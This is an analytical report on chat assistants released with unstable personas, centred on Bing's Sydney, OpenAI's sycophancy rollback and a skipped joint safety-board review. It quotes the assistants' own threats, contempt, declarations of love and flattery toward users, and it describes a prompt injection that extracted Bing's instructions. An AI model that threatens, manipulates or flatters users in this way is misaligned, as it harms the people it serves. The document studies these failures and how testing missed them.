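# How chat assistants with unstable personas get released: testing failures and safety review, 2016 to 2026

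## What a chat assistant's persona is and how a release is reviewed

A chat assistant is a program that answers a person's messages in ordinary language. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Each runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. An assistant's persona is the character, tone and self-description it presents to users. A persona is unstable when it changes in ways its developer did not intend. Between 2016 and 2026, several large companies released assistants with unstable personas. Some threatened or manipulated people, some flattered them, and some praised Hitler. In some cases, the company's own testers had noticed something wrong beforehand.

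*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats a persona as consistent when the speaker's values, and the way their behaviour responds to circumstances, stay the same. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona. By that standard, an assistant that is brisk with a programmer and gentle with a widower is stable, but it becomes unstable if it starts urging the widower to avoid his family.

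### How training makes a persona

In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, articles, code and forum threads. To do this well, it needs some representation of the people in the text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story about a man whose former colleague wants him to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them knows and wants. The same model can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel between strangers, each in the right voice. At this stage it has no character of its own, but a developer can already get a crude assistant from it by formatting the text as a dialogue in which one party is helpful, because the most likely continuation is then also helpful.

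Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days, describes the steps. Trainers first tune the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, reward signals score each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI combines signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (the company's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes the assistant's character. Too much weight on being liked favours sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the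 expense of truth or the user's interest.

Marks and Lindsey, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, and Olah describe post-training as selecting and refining one character, "the Assistant", from the many that a model can simulate. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code and it began to express wishes to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. They explain that training a model to plant flaws in programs makes its whole character more like one who would do so. If they are right, a developer updating a product cannot count on changing one habit without affecting others. They do not claim the general idea as their own and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) adds that the Assistant is distinct from other characters in a model's internal representations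 as well as in its behaviour. However, the model can still take on those other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments on three models that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the Assistant.

The last adjustment is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the software places before the conversation and that users normally do not see. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) calls it the "metaprompt" and gives as an example an instruction to reply in the user's preferred language. For each reply, Bing's software sent the model the user's message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results.

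### Three ways a persona becomes unstable

A reply therefore depends on the trained model, the conversation so far, and the instructions and other material supplied with the conversation. Any of these can make a persona go wrong.

Persona drift occurs when an assistant moves away from its intended persona during a single conversation. In an invented example, a user's fourth message asks what to cook, and the assistant gives him a recipe for lentil soup. At the ninetieth message, after hours of talk about his loneliness, it tells him that it understands him better than his friends ever will. The model and its instructions are the same at both points. Only the text that the model is continuing has changed, so a test that stops after one answer cannot detect the drift.

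A shift caused by an update affects every message in a conversation, from the first, and every user who gets the new version. Suppose that on Monday a woman describes her plan for a café and the assistant points out that the rent is high. On Tuesday, after an update, she sends the same message and the assistant tells her that she is a born entrepreneur who should quit her job today. Such updates are routine. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. Each update could combine many small changes that staff had tested separately. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the audience at 500 million people a week, so even a subtle change in the assistant's default manner was a large intervention.

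The third route is a change of instructions or input. For example, a developer might add "be blunt and do not worry about giving offence" to the system prompt, and a user who asks for a football score might then get it with an insult to the losing side's supporters. Search results or the assistant's stored notes about a user can have a similar effect, even if no one at the company changes anything. The model is still the one that passed its tests, so a company that reviews only new models may never review the change.

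### The stages of a release

Companies review releases differently, and several of the stages overlap in practice. OpenAI's account of its process in spring 2025 is unusually detailed, and Microsoft's description of Bing covers parts missing from OpenAI's.

Offline evaluations run the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, without real users, to measure how well it does on tasks that somebody anticipated. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. A single prompt and answer gives little idea of how a model behaves in a long exchange, so Microsoft simulated whole conversations for Bing. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might turn harmful, a second program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Staff revised the labelling guidelines until GPT-4's labels agreed significantly with those of human annotators.

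Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt by testers to make a system behave badly, before or after release, in order to find failures nobody has listed yet. Microsoft uses it to establish that a failure exists, and uses other tests to estimate how common the failure is. What testers can learn depends on which version they get. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of but not how the product will behave, while only the released product fully represents what users meet. A tester of GPT-4o told Sherwood News in autumn 2024 that they had worked through five or six versions in three months (*The crash test dummies for new AI models*). Findings can also go out of date, because companies keep changing a product after testing ends. In 2025, OpenAI's process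 called for red-teaming only for frontier models (the most capable ones) and risky new product features, so a routine personality change could be released without it.

Safety evaluations test whether a model meets a set standard on particular harms. In OpenAI's process they were launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result alone was enough to stop a release. The company wrote that they were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". It also tested how models answered high-stakes questions about suicide and health, and checked whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It had tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

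OpenAI informally calls the next stage the vibe check. Experienced staff spend time talking to the model and judge whether it comes across as helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Model Spec. This can pick up behaviour that no test covers, but it produces an impression, which is hard to weigh against good test scores.

An A/B test then gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings and usage with those of everyone else. This shows whether people prefer the new version, at least in the short run. It also exposes the public to the model for the first time, before anyone has given final approval.

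At the approval stage, people weigh all this and decide whether to ship. This is where the safety review, meaning the company process and the people in it that must approve a model or feature, has formal power. Microsoft centralised this step. According to its *7 takeaways from a year of building generative AI responsibly*, its responsible-AI specialists examine the red-teaming results and what each product team has done to find, measure and manage risks. Microsoft also applied this review to every flagship model added to the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Approvers can stop a release for a reason that no test captures, and they can also ship despite their testers' unease, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

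A staged release admits users gradually so that the developer can see how they use the product in ways testers did not. Microsoft used a waiting list for Bing and changed the system daily during the preview. Daily changes fix problems faster, but the version in use soon differs from the one that passed review.

Monitoring measures how often failures happen in real use, which no earlier stage can establish. In its November 2025 safety report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI explained that live measurements can show how common a risk is, while its offline tests use cases near the worst, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. A score of 80 per cent on such tests does not mean that one in five real conversations goes wrong. If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the last resort is a rollback to an earlier version, and it then matters how fast the company can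 carry it out. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about a day, and the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap.

In the process OpenAI described, only the safety evaluations could block a launch on their own. Offline scores, vibe checks and A/B results informed a judgement about whether to launch. After the rollback, the company promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as blocking concerns too, even when the only evidence of a problem was qualitative. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model also had to pass evaluations of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) before staff could use it internally. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is harder to tell whether a fault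 of tone or character alone would stop a release.

### Misuse and misconduct

In one invented test, the tester poses as a poisoner and asks for a poison recipe, and the model passes if it refuses. In a second invented test, the tester poses as a man who has stopped taking his medication and believes that strangers on the bus are sending him signals. He asks for nothing forbidden, but the model fails if it praises his belief as insightful.

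The poisoner's request tests for misuse, where a hostile user wants a harmful output and the assistant should withhold it. The case of the man on the bus tests for assistant misconduct, which means treating an ordinary user badly when he wants help or company. Misuse is easier to test because the tester can write down the forbidden content beforehand, and one answer is often enough to judge the result. Misconduct may lie in tone or build up over dozens of exchanges, and there may be no request to refuse. The person at risk may also enjoy it. Users give flattery a thumbs-up, so an A/B test can record this failure as an improvement.

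The remedies for misuse by users and manipulation by the assistant also differ. Terms of service bind users, so they don't protect a user whom the assistant itself is manipulating. During a dispute over OpenAI's safety framework in April 2025, an outside researcher told Fortune (2025), on condition of anonymity, that terms of service could deal with malicious uses of persuasion, and that such risks are hard to evaluate before release. The point about evaluation is fair. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were growing more persuasive.

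Red-teamers have mostly worked on misuse. The four who spoke to Sherwood News said OpenAI told testers to draw the model into things like cyberattacks and influence campaigns. Red-teaming can also catch misconduct if testers happen on it. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that red-teamers found GPT-4o's voice mode occasionally answering in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked to.

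OpenAI's standard tests began to cover misconduct in October 2025, when the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline set. The emotional reliance test checks for content that breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. By November, the pre-release review of GPT-5.1 also covered conversations with users who show signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. However, a model can score worse on one of these tests and still be released. In July 2026 OpenAI published scores for a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, and the voice mode that preceded it. The score for illicit behaviour, a misuse category, rose from 0.74 to 0.97, but the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and OpenAI released the model. The drop may be noise, but OpenAI had built the test set around cases that its existing voice models handled poorly, which should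 have favoured the new model.

### What the evidence can bear

Outsiders learn about these reviews from sources that vary widely in reliability. Company post-mortems are the best guide to dates and procedures, because only the company has the records, but the company also has an interest in how it is judged. An admission that embarrasses the company, such as OpenAI's statement that some testers had felt the model was slightly off, therefore deserves more trust than its promises of reform or its explanation of the cause. OpenAI itself called its explanation an early assessment.

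Press reports that quote unnamed staff can reveal what a company leaves out. Readers cannot judge an unnamed person's position or motives, so a claim needs a second source or a document before anyone relies on it heavily. Staff may stay anonymous for reasons other than a grievance. Two of Sherwood's four red-teamers withheld their names because of non-disclosure agreements, and most of the four thought the process was sound.

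Sworn testimony is strong evidence of what a witness saw or did, because the witness is named, risks a penalty for lying and may be cross-examined. It is weaker evidence of what colleagues intended, particularly when the witness testifies years later and has a stake in the case. A lawsuit's allegations are one side's claims until a court tests them, although an internal document quoted in a complaint is useful evidence apart from those claims. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, counts at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o and cautions that a death after long conversations does not by itself show that the conversations caused it.

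Experiments can show cause because researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant, but the conditions they test can differ from those of a released product. Lu and colleagues studied three models that anyone can download, partly with simulated users. Their results are good evidence that models of this type can drift, but only indirect evidence about what went wrong inside Bing or Grok.

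## Microsoft's Bing Chat, 2022 to 2023

On 23 March 2016, seven years before Bing Chat, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to appeal to teenagers, on Twitter. The company said it had stress-tested Tay and run user studies beforehand. Within a day, according to Semafor, Tay was using a racist slur and calling feminism a "cancer". Motherboard reported that it also denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler. Gary Marcus, in *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, writes that Microsoft withdrew Tay 16 hours after its release. Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who apologised, pointed out that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft bot in China, had never faced such abuse from users.

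Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said in February 2023 that Tay had been a catalyst. He said the company believed AI would be among the most important technologies anyone had seen, and that it had to solve these problems to avoid repeating the mistake. In June 2022 Microsoft published a Responsible AI Standard, a 27-page document on how its product teams should apply its principles. Microsoft had mainly learned from Tay to expect hostile users, and much of its later testing of Bing also focused on them.

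### The test in India

Bing Chat grew out of an older project code-named Sydney. A Microsoft spokesperson said in February 2023 that the company had begun testing Sydney in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". *Microsoft Admits to Testing Deranged Bing AI Long Before Officially Launching It* quotes a statement to its author, Al-Sibai, that dates the start only to "more than a year ago". The name evidently covered several models in turn. *Mikhail Parakhin*, a third-party summary of a 2026 podcast interview with the manager who had run Bing, reports that the Indian test at first used a model Microsoft had built with the chipmaker NVIDIA, not one from OpenAI.

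In the summer of 2022 OpenAI gave Microsoft its next model, later released as GPT-4, and the two companies began red-teaming it together late that summer. Jordi Ribas, Microsoft's corporate vice president for search and AI, told a reporter in February 2023 that the technology still fell short of what Microsoft needed in November 2022 because it made things up.

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted a complaint titled "this AI chatbot 'Sidney' is misbehaving" on Microsoft's support forum. He wrote that the bot "became rude" after he compared it to a robot called Sophia. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reproduces the replies that Gupta posted. When he warned that he might report the bot, it answered that nobody would listen to him or believe him, and that he was "alone and powerless" and "irrelevant and doomed".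 When he mentioned sharing screenshots, it called him delusional or paranoid. Willison (2023) quotes another of the bot's replies, "I am perfect and superior."

A customer service representative replied that she was not sure she understood the post and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Marcus found another post, dated 5 December, that he thought anticipated how the bot behaved in February, when it insisted on false claims and used passive-aggressive emoticons.

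Fortune could not independently confirm that Gupta's transcripts were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on them when the magazine asked. The best reason to believe them is their date. In November 2022 the public did not know that Bing could be hostile, so a hoaxer would have had to invent the behavior months before reporters encountered it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta swore at the bot and threatened to expose it as his frustration grew. This makes the exchange less typical of ordinary use, although testers are supposed to provoke a system.

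Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter on 19 February 2023 that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He added that his team had been focusing on accuracy, responsible-AI issues and security. After others pointed to the forum, he acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis. His first statement was wrong but may well have been sincere, because the representative's reply suggests that complaints posted on the forum did not reliably reach the people who built the bot. There was later also a dispute over whether a safety board shared by Microsoft and OpenAI had approved a test in India.

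It is not known which model Gupta was talking to. If it was an early version of GPT-4, his complaint was a direct warning about the product Microsoft was about to launch. If it was an older model, the warning was weaker, since the new model might have behaved better, but the complaint was still a reason to repeat the conversation on the new model.

### Ten days in February 2023

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, just after Google presented its own chatbot, Bard. Users had to join a waiting list for access, but within a week Microsoft had testers in more than 169 countries.

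Problems appeared almost immediately, and Willison (2024) lists the main reports by date in *Notes from Bing Chat*. On 10 February the technology site Ars Technica reported that Bing had revealed its secrets after a prompt injection, in which a user types text that the model treats as new instructions. On 14 February the site described Bing's erratic response to an Ars Technica article. A day later Willison published a collection of conversations with Bing, titled with a line from one of them, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

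In another exchange, a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing, and Bing argued with him about the date. It repeatedly said the year was 2022, called him "wrong, confused and rude" and suggested that his phone had a virus. Silicon Republic cautioned that such screenshots were hard to verify, though several users and news organisations had reported similar replies.

The best-known conversation appeared in the New York Times on 16 February. Kevin Roose, the paper's technology columnist, reported that the chatbot had called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape its role as a search engine, declared that it loved him and told him he was not happily married. He wrote that the exchange had unsettled him so much that he could not sleep. Microsoft did not dispute his account, and Scott told him that these things "would be impossible to discover in the lab".

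Microsoft had already published a first account, *The new Bing & Edge*, the evening before, on 15 February. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that did not fit "our designed tone". Microsoft also reported that 71 per cent of ratings on Bing's answers were thumbs-up. Both could be true because most people were asking for information, and a few hundred frightening conversations would barely change an average over all answers.

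On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting one question and its reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new conversation, and the model no longer received the earlier text. When users asked about Sydney or about its feelings, Bing now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Some users wanted longer chats, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day. Microsoft also added a turn counter and a choice of three tones, "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative".

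### What Microsoft's tests measured

*The new Bing*, Microsoft's document on its approach to responsible AI, gives the fullest description of the testing. The available version dates from April 2023, two months after the incident. It describes an "updated" measurement system and says that staff kept adding tests as they found new problems, so readers cannot tell which parts existed on launch day. Some parts certainly did, because a blog post by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, which Semafor quoted in February, had already mentioned the "bespoke measurement pipelines" his teams built before release.

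From late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI first red-teamed GPT-4 alone, without added safeguards, to find ways it could be misused and the limits of its abilities. A mixed team of experts then ran many rounds of red-teaming on the Bing application, with the search engine and safeguards attached. According to Microsoft, this showed how "adversarial actors" could exploit the system. Another group, which Microsoft calls non-adversarial stress-testers, also looked for shortcomings. This group was the most likely to see Bing mistreat an ordinary user, but the document doesn't describe what they tried or found.

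Microsoft calculated how well Bing avoided harmful content from simulated conversations, which were based on templates written by experts and labelled by GPT-4. It also had metrics for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and ungrounded content (statements not supported by the search results and other material supplied to the model). Staff reran the measurements whenever the product or its safeguards changed.

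These methods fit some of the behaviour reported in February much better than the rest.

| Reported behaviour | Closest measure | Would it have caught the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing its instructions | Jailbreak metric, red-teaming | Yes, if testers tried similar prompts |
| Giving the year as 2022 | Ungrounded-content metric | Probably the wrong date, but not the insults |
| Threatening a user | Harmful-content labels | Plausibly, if a simulated conversation got that far |
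| Calling a user irrelevant and doomed | Harmful-content labels | Only if the guidelines counted contempt for the user as harm |
| Declaring love and disparaging a marriage | None listed | Unlikely |
| Hostile replies about press coverage of Bing | None listed for tone | Unlikely, and statements taken from an article would count as grounded |

The declaration of love is the hardest case to detect. It contains no slur, dangerous instructions or forbidden subject, and a labeller shown only one such message might take it for harmless role play. It was disturbing because a search engine produced it unasked and kept returning to the subject with a married man. To detect that, a test needs a standard for how Bing should treat its user and enough of the conversation to show the change. Microsoft complained that long chats departed from its intended tone, yet none of the three metrics named in the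 document measures tone.

The simulated conversations also had limits, because an expert had to imagine a harm before writing a template for a conversation that "could result" in harmful content. The document does not say how long these conversations were. If they ended after six exchanges, they would have missed a failure that Microsoft reported in conversations of 15 or more questions. The company wrote that it learned of this "conversational drift" during the preview, so either the earlier tests did not produce it or nobody recognised it when they did.

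Microsoft's classifiers would have had the same difficulty. These separate programs checked prompts and replies for material such as violence, self-harm or hate speech, and Bing could then withhold a reply or change the subject. They could block a threat after the model had written it, but they did not change the model's manner, and they might have missed a possessive message written in polite language.

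### Why Bing behaved as it did

Microsoft attributed Bing Chat's behavior to long conversations. It said the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes reflected the user's tone. Both explanations fit how a language model works, since each reply continues the text before it, including the model's own earlier replies. When most of that text is a quarrel, the model is likely to continue the quarrel. Gupta's exchange fits the second explanation well, because he and the bot grew more hostile together. Later experiments measured persona drift directly in other models.

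Microsoft added that most users would never see the problem, because it took a lot of prompting. Its figures only partly support this. It reported that about 1 per cent of chats had 50 or more messages, which is about 25 exchanges if both sides' messages count. At least 1 per cent of chats, or 10,000 in every million, must therefore have reached 15 questions, and the share was probably higher.

Conversation length cannot explain all of Bing's erratic behavior, since its argument with a user about the year began with a request for film times. Bing was calmer after Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns, but this does not prove that length had been the cause, because Microsoft was changing the system daily and Bing had also begun to decline questions about itself.

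Several outside observers suspected that Bing's post-training was poor or unfinished. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a forum post that collected many of the early conversations, described the fine-tuning as seeming surprisingly bad, since many of the failures were new or worse than ChatGPT's. It also suggested, more worryingly, that such behaviour might be harder to remove from larger models. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, because ChatGPT began to offer GPT-4 in March 2023, after months of OpenAI's own post-training, without a comparable run of threats and declarations of love.

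In a comment that Willison highlighted, the writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had received the model before OpenAI applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. He suggested that OpenAI might have refused to share the valuable ratings it had collected for ChatGPT. Microsoft would then have had to train the model's manner quickly by some cheaper method. Branwen was speculating as an outsider, but his account would explain why two assistants with related models behaved so differently.

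Later accounts of the training conflict. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that Bing used an unreleased version of GPT-4 that had not received further training, which supports Branwen's general idea. A New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, who had interviewed Microsoft's executives, describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from the company's version of GPT-4, which is the training Branwen thought was missing. Both accounts could be right if most of that work came after the launch, or if Microsoft did too little of it beforehand or did it badly. Windows Central mentioned in February 2023 that Microsoft was already using this kind of human feedback to improve the chat. Without a dated record of the model's versions, nobody outside the companies can determine how much training the launch model had received.

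According to the summary of Parakhin's 2026 interview, Sydney's personality was also deliberately shaped. If that is accurate, some of the assertiveness may have been a design choice that went too far, although Microsoft said at the time that the tone was unintended. The summary is second-hand, so it is weak evidence for either explanation.

Search results were another possible cause. Ribas explained in Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* that a component called the Orchestrator generated search queries during a conversation and fed the results to the model. This kept answers up to date, but articles about Bing's behaviour could also become part of its input. If a user asked about the prompt injection of 10 February, the software might retrieve a report that described the chatbot as vulnerable and named the people who had tricked it. The model then had to continue a conversation that included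 a news story about itself. This could plausibly explain the hostile replies about journalists in mid-February.

Search results may have made Sydney's behaviour worse in February, and they gave it new targets, but they did not create it. The bot was already belittling Gupta when he posted his transcripts in November, before there was any press coverage of a hostile Sydney for a search engine to retrieve. Most likely, post-training had only weakly established the model's intended persona, and long or heated conversations, and sometimes stories about the model itself, then made it depart from that persona.

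### OpenAI's warning and the race with Google

According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 that rushing the model into Bing without more training was risky, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre responses would take time. Microsoft went ahead with the release. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* called the warning prescient.

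The Journal's report that OpenAI warned Microsoft against rushing Bing's launch rests on unnamed people familiar with the companies' relationship. Several outlets repeated the report without confirming it independently, including Business Standard in *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). Anyone at OpenAI who spoke to the Journal, four months after Bing's embarrassing launch, also had a motive to recall having foreseen the problems. But the claim fits how OpenAI handled its own product. It kept GPT-4 out of ChatGPT until March, while Microsoft released a version to the public in February. On this account, OpenAI could advise delay, but only Microsoft could decide whether to launch Bing.

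The Journal also reported that OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, while Microsoft was still building OpenAI's technology into Bing. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. Others argued that Microsoft could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success made delaying the new Bing look riskier.

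Google was the larger commercial target. Fortune (2023) noted that Bing's launch came within days of Bard's unveiling and that critics had found factual errors in both companies' demonstrations. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge on launch day that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* raises the common suspicion that Microsoft hurried to get more people to use its search engine, which earns money from advertising. Nadella's boast shows that he had competition in mind, but neither it nor any public document from the launch decision shows that anyone at Microsoft weighed a known persona problem against the launch date and chose the date.

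Microsoft benefited quickly from moving early. Engadget reports that Bing's traffic initially rose by 15 per cent and that people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in the first week. The gain was small compared with ChatGPT's audience, which had reached 200 million monthly users by June, according to an estimate in Business Standard. Still, the bad publicity had not stopped people from trying Bing, which had long trailed its competitors.

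### Whether only a preview could have found it

Microsoft argued in its defence that a limited preview exists to find such problems. The company wrote in its first-week post that development "can't be done solely in the lab". Ribas wrote on 21 February that his team had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab. Scott later told the New Yorker that "you have to experiment in public".

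This argument has considerable merit. Members of the public try things that no tester has listed, and a company cannot learn from a few dozen testers how often a rare failure will occur among millions of users. Microsoft also limited the number of people exposed by using a waiting list, and it did not let children's accounts sign up. When the reports came in, it published a diagnosis within eight days of the launch and a remedy within ten.

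But Scott overstated the difficulty when he said "impossible". By Microsoft's own account, the failure needed about 15 questions and some provocation, which one tester could manage in an afternoon. Lab tests could have revealed the behaviour, though not how common it would be. Semafor reporter Louise Matsakis argued that executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but that after Tay they should have known that chatbots behave erratically when users provoke them.

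The November complaint also weakens the defence, because it shows that Microsoft had already run the kind of public trial it was recommending, that the trial had produced the failure, and that the result had not reached the people deciding on the launch. It does not show that a laboratory would have found the problem, since Gupta was a member of the public using a product under test. The representative who responded on the forum did not know what Sydney was. A public trial helps only if someone collects the complaints, recognises a serious one among many trivial ones and has the authority to delay the next stage.

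Microsoft also did not initially tell the February testers that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. They joined the preview without knowing about Gupta's complaint, which described the bot's contemptuous replies in detail and was posted 76 days before the launch. Microsoft limited conversation length 86 days after his post and two days after publicly describing the problem.

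## The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review their most capable new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft gave search users in India answers from an early version of GPT-4 without going to the board first. This is the best-established fact in the story because Microsoft has admitted it. Much of the rest comes from former OpenAI employees and directors, some of whom spoke under oath, and from press summaries that confuse separate incidents.

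### What the board was for

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a policy paper for the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, dates the paper to 26 October 2023 (*2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, 2023). That is about a year after the test in India, and the rules may have been looser in 2022.

According to the paper, the companies established the board's procedures in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was to be reviewed before its first release or its "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a product such as Bing. Teams at both companies prepared documents for the board on how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. These could include results from adversarial testing and outside evaluations. Microsoft then ran its own second review, which examined the model inside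 the finished product, with its filters and other safeguards in place.

A trigger based on capability suits some dangers better than others. If a new model can write working malware and its predecessor could not, it crosses a threshold and the board reviews it. But if a new system prompt makes an approved model sulk when users correct it, the model has gained no new capability, so the trigger would not send it back to the board.

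In its description of the board, Microsoft mentions no penalty for a company that releases a model without a review and does not explain how the board would find out. Difficult questions inside Microsoft went to its Responsible AI Council, chaired by Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, but OpenAI had no part in that council. The companies' private contracts may have contained stronger remedies. In the one known case of a missed review, the reported consequence was that approval came later.

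### The GPT-4 test in India

The accusation became public in June 2024, in a New York Times article (Roose, 2024). It came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Colleagues had told him that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

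Kokotajlo was partly repeating what others had told him. He had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, even though he believed that refusing could cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. That is a good reason to think he was sincere, but he could still have been misinformed.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied the claims, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He also said that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. The denial was consistent with the company's statement about "earlier models", which Semafor had published in February 2023.

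Shaw then reversed himself. He said Microsoft had done more research and found that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. A flight is a trial on a limited group of users. He acknowledged that the safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand and said it was approved afterwards.

Microsoft changed its position after the Times published its article, according to the article's updated text. A reprint from June 2024 already includes Shaw's second statement, so Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), an Indian newspaper's summary of a New Yorker investigation, is wrong to place the change after the New Yorker published its article in April 2026. The NZ Herald carried the first version of the Times article, which has only the denial, so readers can still find the old position without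 its correction.

Shaw did not say in either statement who at Microsoft authorised the test or when the later approval came. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had advised against the test. According to Business Standard, The Wall Street Journal reported a similar warning in 2023, but that warning was against putting GPT-4 into Bing at all, so Madhyamam may have merged the two.

Shaw's admission establishes which company's model was involved and that no review came first. It also makes it more likely, but does not prove, that Deepa Gupta was arguing with an early GPT-4 in November 2022. Bing was only mixing in that model's results, so something else may have written the replies he posted.

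The admission does not cover Kokotajlo's claim that reports of strange behaviour reached the safety board. Parakhin, who ran Bing, had at first said his team received no such complaints. Both men could be right if the reports went to OpenAI and nobody passed them to the Bing team. Kokotajlo's colleagues may also have been thinking of the public complaints in February 2023, which came after the launch but before Bing was open to everyone.

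### How OpenAI's directors found out

OpenAI's board of directors was separate from the safety board and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the New Yorker, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, the director Tasha McCauley learned of the Indian test by chance. As she was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored".

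The employee's wording suggests that some staff regarded the missing review as a violation well before anyone discussed it publicly. Hilton's recollection supports this, but he is not a wholly independent witness, because he and Kokotajlo belonged to the same group of former employees who publicly criticised OpenAI in 2024.

It is less clear what Altman knew. Saying that he neglected to mention the test implies that he knew about it, but according to Madhyamam's summary, Microsoft kept it from OpenAI's leadership at the time. If Altman did know, he left the directors without information they needed to supervise the partnership; otherwise, Microsoft had not told its own partner about the test. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which also says that Altman did not mention the test, notes that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

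### GPT-4's features and GPT-4 Turbo

Press summaries tend to conflate the Indian test with two other disputes. One is about whether OpenAI told its directors the truth when it reportedly said that the safety board had approved certain features of GPT-4. Microsoft's actions in India have no bearing on that question, which the safety board's approval records would answer.

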